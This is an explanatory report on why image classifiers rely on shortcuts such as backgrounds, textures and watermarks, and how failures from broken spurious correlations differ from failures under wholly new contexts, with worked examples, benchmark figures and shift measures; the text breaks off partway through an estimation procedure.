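# How neural networks generalise when the whole context changes, compared with when a spurious correlation breaks

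## What do spurious correlation and context shift mean?

A neural network classifier maps an input, such as a photograph, to a label, such as "cat". Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these until the network's outputs mostly match the labels that people have given to a collection of examples. The goal is for the network to perform well on inputs outside that collection too, which researchers call generalisation. Networks tend to generalise well when the new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, and often much less well when they do not.

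Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is later tested or used on. Accuracy on data from a different distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The term "distribution shift" covers very different situations. A spurious correlation breaks when a cue the network relied on, such as the grass behind a cow, stops appearing together with the label. Context shift occurs when the whole setting is new, with place, lighting and surrounding objects all changing at once, while what counts as a cow stays the same.

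### Empirical risk minimisation

The standard way to train a network is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): pool all the training examples and choose the parameters that give the smallest average loss. With $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, a network $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, and a loss $\ell$ that is large when a prediction is bad, the ERM solution is

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

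The goal of training is to minimise the risk, $R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)]$, which is the expected loss over the distribution $P$ that generates the data. $P$ is unknown, so the risk can't be computed, and ERM minimises the average training loss instead. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) sets out when this substitution is sound. The examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the average training loss must converge to the risk uniformly over every function the learner could choose. If the test data come from a different distribution $Q$, a low average training loss guarantees nothing about the loss under $Q$.

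The formula also doesn't distinguish the shape of an animal from the carpet under it. Each matters only insofar as it lowers the average loss. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) claims that ERM exploits every correlation in the pooled data, and that performance inevitably collapses once the shortcuts vanish. That is a fair account of what the objective permits, but "inevitably" is too strong, as a simple example with cats and dogs shows.

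### Indoor cats and outdoor dogs

In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) built a training set in which most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs were outdoors. They took its 1,700 photographs from Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 photographs with annotated objects. Outdoor cats and indoor dogs made up 12%, 6% or 1% of the training set.

Two quite different tests are possible.

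- **The broken-pairing test.** The photographs show the same sorts of indoor and outdoor scenes as before, but now half of them are outdoor cats and indoor dogs. Location no longer helps to predict the animal.
- **The new-settings test.** The photographs show cats and dogs in places that never occurred in training: on a snowfield at dusk, say, or on the deck of a ship.

Suppose 12% of the training photographs were exceptions. A network that ignored the animals and answered "cat" for every indoor photograph and "dog" for every outdoor one would score 88% on fresh photographs resembling the training set. It would score 50% on the broken-pairing test, where it would get every outdoor cat and every indoor dog wrong. Liang and Zou's ERM networks did better, averaging 84.0% on a balanced test set of 576 photographs after training with 12% exceptions and 75.9% after training with 1%. So they had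 learned a good deal about the animals, but location still caused some of their errors.

Liang and Zou used a separate split for the new-settings test, and researchers still use it. In the *HSFM* (2026) version, the training set has 611 cats on sofas or beds and 512 dogs with benches or bikes, and the test set has 201 cats and 259 dogs, all with shelves.

### Core features, spurious correlations and shortcuts

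A core feature is a property that determines the label and keeps the same relation to it in every setting. For cats and dogs, the animal's shape is the obvious candidate. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal version of this definition. Write $p$ for probabilities in training and $q$ for probabilities at test time. A value $z$ of a core feature occurs in both distributions, so $p(z)\,q(z) \neq 0$, and each label $y$ has the same probability given $z$ in both, so $p(y \mid z) = q(y \mid z)$.

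Non-core features can violate this condition in two ways, one in each test. In the broken-pairing test, a familiar feature's relation to the label changes, which Ye and colleagues call correlation shift. For example, if there are equal numbers of cats and dogs and the 12% exceptions in training are split evenly between them, $p(\text{cat} \mid \text{indoors})$ is 0.88 in training, while $q(\text{cat} \mid \text{indoors})$ is 0.5 at test time. In the new-settings test, features appear that were absent from training, which Ye and colleagues call diversity shift. For "ship's deck", $q(z)$ is positive and $p(z)$ is zero, so $p(\text{cat} \mid \text{ship's deck})$ is undefined and the training data contain no evidence about what a ship's deck implies. Ye and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate the amount of each shift.

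*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to tables of numbers instead of images. It creates diversity shift by removing a connected region from the training data and testing the model on that region, where the rule that generates the outcomes is the same as elsewhere.

The older term "covariate shift" does not distinguish between the two tests. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while the probability of each label given the input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. Its example is a network trained on images of dogs in front of grass and then tested on an image of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. $P(Y \mid X)$ for the whole image also stays the same in the broken-pairing test, because a photograph of an outdoor cat is a photograph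 of a cat in either test. The broken-pairing test instead changes the probability of the label given one part of the image, the location.

A spurious correlation is a property of the data, whether or not a network uses it. The word "shortcut" is best kept for a spuriously correlated feature that the network uses to predict. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the positions no longer matched. Classifying by shape and classifying by position both fit the training images perfectly, so the training data alone could not show which rule the experimenters intended.

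A bachelor's thesis from Delft shows the gap between correlation and shortcut more clearly. Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, placed handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds and gave each digit its own private set of backgrounds. The background alone therefore always identified the digit in training. Hidayat then reshuffled the same backgrounds among the digits. With only a few backgrounds per digit, a small network's answers followed the background almost every time. With eight per digit they followed it in 26.9% of cases, and with 32 or more the network read over 91% of the reshuffled digits correctly. The correlation was perfect throughout. Once there were too many backgrounds to learn easily, the network largely stopped using it. (Why networks take shortcuts at all is a question in its own right.)

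### Groups, domains and what to measure

Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut, because most examples follow the correlation. Researchers therefore usually divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and attribute, and measure worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors, make four groups. Liang and Zou's ERM networks had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5% when 12% of the training examples broke the correlation and 56.2% when 1% did, both well below their average accuracies.

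The gap can be far larger. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained by ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and hair colour was correlated with gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

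Context shift is usually described in terms of domains. A domain is a set of examples collected under common conditions, such as at one hospital or with one camera. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, treats each dataset as a mixture of domains. In what the paper calls subpopulation shift, the test domains all occur in training and only their proportions change. In domain generalisation, the model trains on several domains and is tested on new ones. For instance, the benchmark's wildlife dataset has 323 camera locations, some of which are held back for testing.

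Koh and colleagues typically score subpopulation shift by performance on the worst domain and domain generalisation by average performance over the test data. Each measure is sensible for its own problem, but the headline figures for a broken correlation and a new context often measure different things. Anyone comparing them to see which shift is harder has to allow for that.

### Many changes at once

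A network can pass the broken-pairing test by ignoring location, though training it to do so may be hard. Everything it needs has appeared in training, including a few outdoor cats. In the new-settings test, many features change at once, so no single one explains a failure. On the ship's deck, the light, surfaces and nearby objects are different, and the animal may be standing in an unfamiliar way. Some of these are familiar features in new combinations, and others have values the network has never processed, so training did little to determine how its internal features would respond. A network could fail here without having taken any shortcut. *Feature Contamination* describes one way this can happen, in which networks learn features uncorrelated with the label alongside the predictive ones and then generalise badly under shift.

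How much has to change before a context counts as new depends partly on the definition used. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) compared two definitions. By the first, an image is out of context if particular objects that usually accompany the target are missing, as in a photograph of an aeroplane's cabin with no sky in view. By the second, an image is out of context if the overall scene, as described by captions, differs from the scenes in which the target usually appears, as in a photograph that has plenty of sky but is unusual overall. This report uses "context shift" for the broader kind, in which many surrounding features change together.

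Real shifts mix broken correlations with new contexts. Hidayat also tested the digits on backgrounds that had never appeared in training, and pointed out that this changes the context and also breaks the shortcut, because the backgrounds that predicted the digit are gone. Koh and colleagues note that a test domain may be present in training but very rare, which fits neither category cleanly. With 1% exceptions to the correlation, Liang and Zou's training set has about 17 photographs of outdoor cats and indoor dogs combined. Without them, an outdoor cat would be a new combination of a familiar animal and a familiar setting.

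Liang and Zou's shelf experiment shows how much the mixture can matter. They fixed a test set of 129 dogs with shelves, kept the training cats on sofas and beds, and varied only the training dogs. When those dogs appeared with cabinets and beds, ERM classified 84.4% of the test dogs correctly. When they appeared with boats and surfboards, it classified only 24.0% correctly. No training set was built from photographs with shelves, so the nominal context was new every time. A network that was simply unsure should score near 50%, unless it defaulted to "cat" when in doubt. The more likely explanation for 24% is that when the training dogs appeared with boats and surfboards, an indoor setting became a strong sign of a cat, and shelves are indoors. If so, much of the loss in accuracy on this test of new settings came from breaking the correlation between cats and indoor settings.

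### The senses of "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that arises from chance or a common cause. Machine learning researchers mostly use the term in other senses, which vary between papers. Bell and Wang (2026) surveyed 287 papers in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. Of these, 126 judged correlations by whether they generalise to unseen data, 104 by whether they are relevant to the task, 80 by whether they do social or ethical harm, and 53 by whether a human would use them. Only 12 relied on causation. A paper could be counted in more than one group. Some works also switch between senses. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) begins with the statistical meaning, but the problem in its worked example is that an attribute occurs with more than one label, so a model relying on it will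 mislabel some images.

A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. Bell and Wang point out that the range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon drives both. The relation is non-causal but stable, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. Abusive comments online mention minority groups disproportionately often. A detector that uses this stable correlation will flag innocent mentions of those groups, which is harmful whether or not the correlation ever weakens.

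The stability sense of "spurious" is the one that matters for comparing a broken correlation with a new context. In this sense, a correlation is spurious if it links a non-core feature to the label in training and then weakens, vanishes or reverses at test time. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on both the training and test distributions. For example, the correlation between indoor settings and cats is spurious if the model will be tested on indoor dogs, but informative if future photographs will come from the same homes and parks as the training set. Bell and Wang rightly complain that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely specify which distributions they mean.

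Context is often useful information. People recognise a badly blurred keyboard more easily when they can see that it is in an office, and Madras and Zemel note that context helps people with both accuracy and speed. *Contextual Reliability* (2023) argues that the features worth relying on can differ from one context to another, and proposes identifying them for each context before training a model to use only those. So a network that discarded all background would be less accurate wherever the old associations still held, especially on images in which the animal is hard to make out.

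The contrast between the two tests raises three questions. How do the failures differ in their causes and in how to detect them? Is context shift worse once the measurements are comparable and we account for any broken shortcut inside the new context? Does any training method reliably beat ERM on either test?

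## Why do networks rely on backgrounds, textures and other shortcuts?

In the cats and dogs example, the animal's shape determines the label, so a network could reach a low training loss without using location. Two familiar explanations address why it uses location anyway. One is that the core feature, shape, may be only partly informative. If some animals are too blurred to make out, the most accurate predictor on the training distribution must also use location. The other is that location may be simpler than shape, and networks tend to learn simple features before complicated ones.

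In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks where neither explanation applies and found that ERM still used the shortcut. In these tasks, the core feature determines the label perfectly and a linear classifier can use it to separate the classes, while the shortcut matches the label in most examples but not all. They traced the reliance on the shortcut to two mechanisms, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

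### Geometric skew

Take a classifier with one core feature $x_c$, which measures how cat-like the animal's shape is, and one spurious feature $x_s$, which is $+1$ indoors and $-1$ outdoors. The label $y$ is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs. The classifier computes

$$h(x) = w_c x_c + w_s x_s$$

and answers "cat" when the result is positive. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, starts from small weights and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that lowers the average loss. If the classes are separable, the weights keep growing, and their proportions slowly approach those of the max-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest weights, measured by $\sqrt{w_c^2 + w_s^2}$, that gives $y\,h(x) \geq 1$ on every training example.

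The network uses the shortcut because training favours small weights. An animal with an ambiguous shape has $x_c$ near zero, so classifying it by shape alone takes a large $w_c$. A large group usually contains harder cases than a small one. Nagarajan and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits and small photographs, the weights needed to fit the data grew with the number of examples. Fitting the majority, the indoor cats and outdoor dogs, by shape alone therefore takes a larger shape weight than fitting the exceptions.

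Suppose the hardest majority example has $y x_c = 0.5$ and the hardest exception has $y x_c = 2$. With shape alone, the classifier needs $w_c = 2$, because $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, and its weights have size 2. With $w_c = 0.8$ and $w_s = 0.6$, the hardest majority example scores $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 = 1$, the hardest exception scores $0.8 \times 2 - 0.6 = 1$, and the weights have size $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.36} = 1$, half as large. This is the max-margin solution, and it gets every training example right. But an outdoor cat with $x_c = 0.5$, which never occurred in training, scores $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so this classifier calls it a dog, while the shape-only classifier would get it right.

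For the general result, let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions using core features alone, divided by the size needed to fit the whole training set that way. If the spurious feature takes the values $\pm 1$, then, in the simplified form of the theorem,

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\leq\; w_s \;\leq\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

When the correlation is almost perfect, there are few exceptions, so $r$ is near 0 and $w_s$ is at least about 1. When there is no correlation, the groups are equally large, so $r$ is near 1 and $w_s$ is near 0. The bounds are loose between these extremes. In the example, $r = 0.25$, and the bounds allow any $w_s$ from 0 to 3.

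### Statistical skew

Without the hard cases, every cat has $x_c = 1$ and every dog has $x_c = -1$. The max-margin classifier then has $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$, so it doesn't use location. Training that stops after a finite time still doesn't reach this classifier.

Suppose location agrees with the label $y$ in $p = 0.88$ of the examples. At the start both weights are zero and every example has the same loss, so the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of $y$ times the feature. This average is 1 for shape and $0.88 - 0.12 = 0.76$ for location ($2p - 1$ in general), so after one step the classifier gives location 76% as much weight as shape.

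Later steps work against this, because the exceptions now have the larger losses. But by then the losses are shrinking, and the corrections shrink with them. With the exponential loss $e^{-y h(x)}$ and continuous training from zero weights, this small example has an exact solution at time $t$:

$$w_c + w_s = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_c - w_s = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).$$

The weight on location is 23% of the weight on shape at $t = 100$, 11% at $t = 10{,}000$ and still 7% at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Nagarajan and colleagues prove more generally that, without geometric skew, the shortcut's share of the output declines only as $1/\ln t$, and more slowly for stronger correlations.

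The classifier in this example still classifies outdoor cats correctly because $w_c$ exceeds $w_s$. It would fail if the location signal became much stronger at test time (about 4.3 times as strong, at $t = 100$) or if the animal's shape were less clear than in training.

Real training sets have both kinds of skew, so Nagarajan and colleagues built one with only the statistical kind. They took two copies of the same images, added a shortcut that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other, and duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by 10 to 1. Duplication creates no new hard cases, but networks trained on this set still relied more on the shortcut than networks trained on equal numbers of the two copies. This was true both for digits and for small photographs of objects.

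In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs bluish and the rest greenish, with no relation between tint and animal. When all the test photographs were greenish, the network's accuracy fell by 20 points or more. They traced the drop to a correlation, invisible to the eye, between the label and one component of the difference between colour channels. A shift that looks like only a change of context, in this case lighting, can therefore break a correlation that nobody knew was there.

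### Shape against texture

In 2018, a common view of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image, was that they combine edges into parts and parts into shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these in 16 categories and showed them to people and to four CNNs. The networks had trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The result is usually summarised as the shape bias,

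$$B_{\text{shape}} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match the shape and the texture. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, scored 22.1%, and the other three scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Networks can do well on ImageNet without using overall shape. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The patch-based network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0% on this version. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, which shows that the architecture can learn shape when the data require it.

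Whether newer networks still favour texture depends on how it is measured. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) puts ResNet-50's texture choices on conflict images at 70–80%, similar to earlier results. It also shows that removing the texture from the background raises a network's shape bias, even though the object's shape is unchanged. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), people's agreement about which texture the original images contain was only 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.73 for shape.

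Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the people in the 2018 experiment answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have biased them towards shape. Their more fundamental objection is that a forced choice shows which cue is more salient, not how much a network relies on it. To measure reliance, they weakened one cue at a time and checked how much accuracy fell. They smoothed away texture, or cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, which damages shape but leaves the texture within each piece. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

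| | Texture smoothed | 3×3 grid shuffled | 6×6 grid shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 93 | 95 | 65 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 92 | 93 | 64 |
| CLIP ViT (trained on images with captions) | 95 | 96 | 76 |

A network that classified by texture should cope well with shuffling, but the basic ResNet-50 does not. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of small parts. That seems right but incomplete, because the smoothing filter left about half of the measured texture in place, so the first column probably understates how much texture matters. The improvement with newer training is clearer because every network went through the same manipulations. The features that networks rely on also vary by field.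 Networks for satellite images relied heavily on texture, and those for medical images on colour.

More shape bias does not always make a network more robust. Geirhos and colleagues had found that training on repainted images made networks more robust to most distortions, and they attributed this to shape bias. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reported figures that don't fit this explanation. On a standard set of corrupted images, an ordinary ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 21.4% scored 39.8%. One trained only on repainted images had a shape bias of 81.4% but scored slightly less, 38.1%. One trained on both original and repainted images scored highest, at 45.7%, with a shape bias of 34.7%. Another, trained on both and then on the originals alone, had slightly less shape bias than the ordinary network,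 at 20.5%, but scored higher, at 42.3%. *The Shape of Events* (2026) presents a training method that moves a texture-based network's choices towards shape, and rightly describes this as a change of preference, not as proof that the network relies less on texture.

### Backgrounds and watermarks

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran the corresponding experiment on backgrounds in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one test set the new background came from an image of the same class, and in another from a random class. Both sets have the same cut-and-paste artefacts, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of a misleading background. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes scored 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random-class ones.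 One trained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3% and 76.3%, and Xiao and colleagues could not explain the smaller gap.

Networks trained on images with the object removed still classified 40–50% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find a background that made a network assign the image to the background's class. Because they searched for the worst background for each object, this figure is a poor guide to how often backgrounds mislead networks in typical photographs.

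Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested backgrounds on a graded scale instead of sorting them into matching and mismatched. They pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and ranked each pairing by the distance between the object's category and the background's original category in trained classifiers' representations. Accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairings to the most distant. It trended downward in all 35 models, including recent transformers and CLIP, so newer models still depend on backgrounds. But the steady decline depends on how distance is measured, and distances based on language or a dictionary hierarchy gave different curves. On some backgrounds, mostly human environments, accuracy rose with distance.

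Some shortcuts, such as watermarks, are unrelated to the scene. In 2023, Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, while none of the carton photographs in the validation set do. They overlaid a similar transparent watermark on every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and accuracy across the models they tested fell by an average of 10.7 points. On photographs of cartons, the watermark raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 40 points.

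A good part of the 26.7-point drop probably came from the watermark obscuring the object or disturbing the network in some other way, rather than from this shortcut, because the average probability that ResNet-50 assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. The rise in accuracy on actual cartons is better evidence of the shortcut. Carton accuracy also rose by 12 points for CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, and Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in a collection of the kind used to train such models.

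### Is the core feature missing or underweighted?

A network that classifies animal photos by their backgrounds may never have learned to recognise the animal, or it may have learned to but still relied too heavily on the background. The second problem is much easier to fix.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. A network trained on a version in which background and bird always matched had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on the usual test images. It reached 94% on the same birds against a plain grey background, about the same as a network trained without the correlation. The network could therefore recognise the birds, but its predictions often followed the background when the two conflicted.

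The fix they proposed is deep feature reweighting (DFR). A typical classifier has many layers that turn the image into a list of features, and a last layer that adds up those features with weights. DFR proceeds as follows:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the original data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Collect a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from every group, so that the background no longer predicts the label.
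4. Fit a new last layer on this set by logistic regression, with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% with ERM to 92.9% with DFR. GroupDRO, which trains the whole network to minimise the loss on its worst group, reached 91.4%. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 46.9% with ERM, 88.3% with DFR and 88.9% with GroupDRO. Average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell by about four points on both datasets, as expected when a usually helpful cue loses influence.

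Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether GroupDRO learns better features than ERM or only a better last layer. When they retrained the last layer of both, ERM's score on Waterbirds rose from 68.8% to 91.1%, while GroupDRO's changed little, from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no specialised method beat ERM by more than one or two points after this step, which suggests that most of those methods' gains had come from how the last layer weighted the features.

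They also found that methods which give small groups more weight in the loss often got worse late in training, and that retraining the last layer largely reversed this decline. This fits the account of the two skews. Reweighting counteracts the statistical skew, but the max-margin classifier depends on which examples exist, not on their weights. With enough training, the effect of the geometric skew can therefore return.

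The networks tested on Waterbirds had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Izmailov and colleagues took such a network, trained only a new last layer on Waterbirds, and got 88.2%. So the Waterbirds result mostly shows that ERM doesn't destroy bird features the network already had. On the other image datasets, training on the task itself did improve the features.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran a cleaner test, without pretraining, on images that had an easy digit on top as the shortcut and a harder picture below as the core feature. When the two always agreed in training, the network relied completely on the digit and scored 0% on its worst group. A new last layer could still identify the lower picture well when it was a digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. If even 1% of the training images broke the correlation, the network's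 features were almost as useful for identifying the cars and trucks as those of a network trained without the shortcut.

So the core feature can be missing when the correlation is perfect and the core feature is much harder to learn. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) derives a similar outcome for a two-layer network, which learns the spurious feature quickly and barely learns the core feature. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points to an intermediate case, in which the network computes a useful feature in an early layer and discards it before the last layer. Giving the new classifier access to all the layers improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

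DFR also depends on information that ERM lacks. Someone has to know what the shortcut is and collect examples in which it fails. The last layer learns from those examples which features to keep, because the features alone don't show which are core. The success of DFR therefore shows where the fault lies in a trained network, but not that ERM could have avoided the fault with its own data, or that the features would work in a new context. When Kirichenko and colleagues used DFR to reduce an ImageNet network's reliance on backgrounds, accuracy rose significantly on mismatched backgrounds but only slightly on paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

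Bersch and colleagues found signs of both problems in a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and combines information from them. The model sometimes answered wrongly even though many patches pointed to the correct object. The correct category was nearly always among the top five, and a simple rule for choosing between the top two raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to choose the rule. But as backgrounds became more dissimilar, accuracy fell mostly because of other errors, in which few patches identified the object. Weighting the final patch features better would not correct these errors.

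### When one shortcut replaces another

Waterbirds was built with one shortcut, but ordinary photographs contain many. Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars, in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time. An object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches it 95% of the time, independently of the background. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when one or both cues were misleading, compared with images where the cues matched as often as in training.

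| Training method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DFR, both sets of labels | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

When GroupDRO had labels for the background only, the background became less useful for lowering the training loss. The object still predicted the car 95% of the time, so the model relied on it more, and the drop in accuracy from a misleading object more than doubled. With labels for the object only, the model relied more on the background. Even with both sets of labels, DFR left a much larger accuracy gap than GroupDRO when both cues were misleading, so retraining only the last layer was not enough here.

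In the ERM row, two misleading cues together lower accuracy by 69.2 points, far more than the 26.5 points that their separate effects add up to. Kirichenko and colleagues found that on Waterbirds a network's score for an image is roughly its score for the bird plus its score for the background. If the same holds for UrbanCars, the car's score usually outweighs that of one misleading cue, but not two combined. A change of context that alters many familiar cues at once could then cause a severe failure through broken shortcuts alone.

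The evidence for this trade-off is weaker on ImageNet. Training the last layer on repainted images reduced reliance on texture, but the watermark's boost to carton accuracy rose from 30 points to 36, and the background gap grew from 5.2 points to 5.7. The validation set has 50 carton photographs, so the six-point rise amounts to three images.

Li and colleagues' own method trains a separate last layer for each known shortcut, using images altered to disrupt that shortcut. It then combines the layers' predictions according to which alteration the test image resembles. On UrbanCars, it cut the drop in accuracy caused by two misleading cues to 5.9 points. The method needs no labels for individual images, but someone has to list the shortcuts in advance and devise a way to alter each one. Nobody would have listed the carton watermark, for example, before Li and colleagues noticed it.

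## How can the two kinds of shift be measured separately?

A drop in accuracy does not show which kind of shift caused it. Much of the drop on MetaShift's shelf photographs probably came from a broken correlation, even though they looked like a test of new settings. Separating the two kinds of shift requires measures of the data rather than of a particular classifier's performance. Ye and colleagues based their measures on the distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift.

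### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues start from a causal graph with two groups of hidden features, the core features $Z_1$ and the non-core features $Z_2$. Together they produce the image $X$, but only $Z_1$ determines the label $Y$, by the same rule in training and at test. The measures also assume that each label is as common in training as at test. Reweighting the examples can ensure this.

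The next step is to split the non-core features by whether both distributions contain them. With $p$ for training and $q$ for test,

$$\mathcal{S} = \{z \in Z_2 : p(z)\,q(z) = 0\}, \qquad \mathcal{T} = \{z \in Z_2 : p(z)\,q(z) \neq 0\}.$$

Diversity shift comes from $\mathcal{S}$ and correlation shift from $\mathcal{T}$:

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

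Both measures lie between 0 and 1. The first adds up the probability of all features that only one distribution contains. The second adds up the changes in label probabilities for shared features, and its square root gives less weight to features that are rare in either distribution.

Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels, and the only non-core feature is the ground.

| | Grass | Sand | Snow |
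|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training images | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share of test images | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Cows among training images | 90% | 10% | – |
| Cows among test images | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only snow is in $\mathcal{S}$, so the diversity shift is $\frac{1}{2}|0 - 0.5| = 0.25$. On grass, the label probabilities change by $|0.9 - 0.5| + |0.1 - 0.5| = 0.8$, and this change is weighted by $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.25} \approx 0.354$. The numbers for sand are the same, so the correlation shift is $\frac{1}{2}(0.354 \times 0.8 + 0.354 \times 0.8) \approx 0.28$.

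If the test images were half grass and half sand, with no snow, the correlation shift would be 0.40. Adding snow lowers it, although the ground is still just as useless for predicting the animal. Ye and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments. If every test image shows snow, the training and test images have no type of ground in common, so the correlation shift is 0 and the diversity shift is 1. A network that had learned "grass means cow" would lose its shortcut here too, but the measures count the whole shift as diversity shift. The diversity shift also jumps at this point. If 1% of the test images were still on grass and sand, it would be 0.495 instead of 1.

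The result depends on how finely one describes the features. Sand and snow are both pale, so if the feature were "grass or pale ground", the test set would contain nothing new, and the same images would have a diversity shift of 0 and a correlation shift of 0.39. The shelf experiment has the same ambiguity, because shelves were new but indoor settings were not.

Neither measure detects a change in proportions alone. Suppose 1% of the training images and 50% of the test images showed snow, with equal numbers of cows and camels on every kind of ground in both sets. Both shifts would be zero, even though the network might do badly on snow after seeing so little of it in training.

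### Estimating the shifts from images

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real photograph, so Ye and colleagues let a network find the ones that matter:

1. Train a network to tell whether an image came from the training set or the test set. Its first part turns the image into eight numbers. Its second part receives those numbers together with the image's label, and guesses the source.
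2. Put all the images through the first part, and estimate how densely the training and test images each fill the eight-dimensional space. The method is kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every data point and adds up the bumps.
3. Sample 10,000 points from the combined density. Points where either density is practically zero count towards diversity shift, and points where both are clearly above zero count towards correlation shift.

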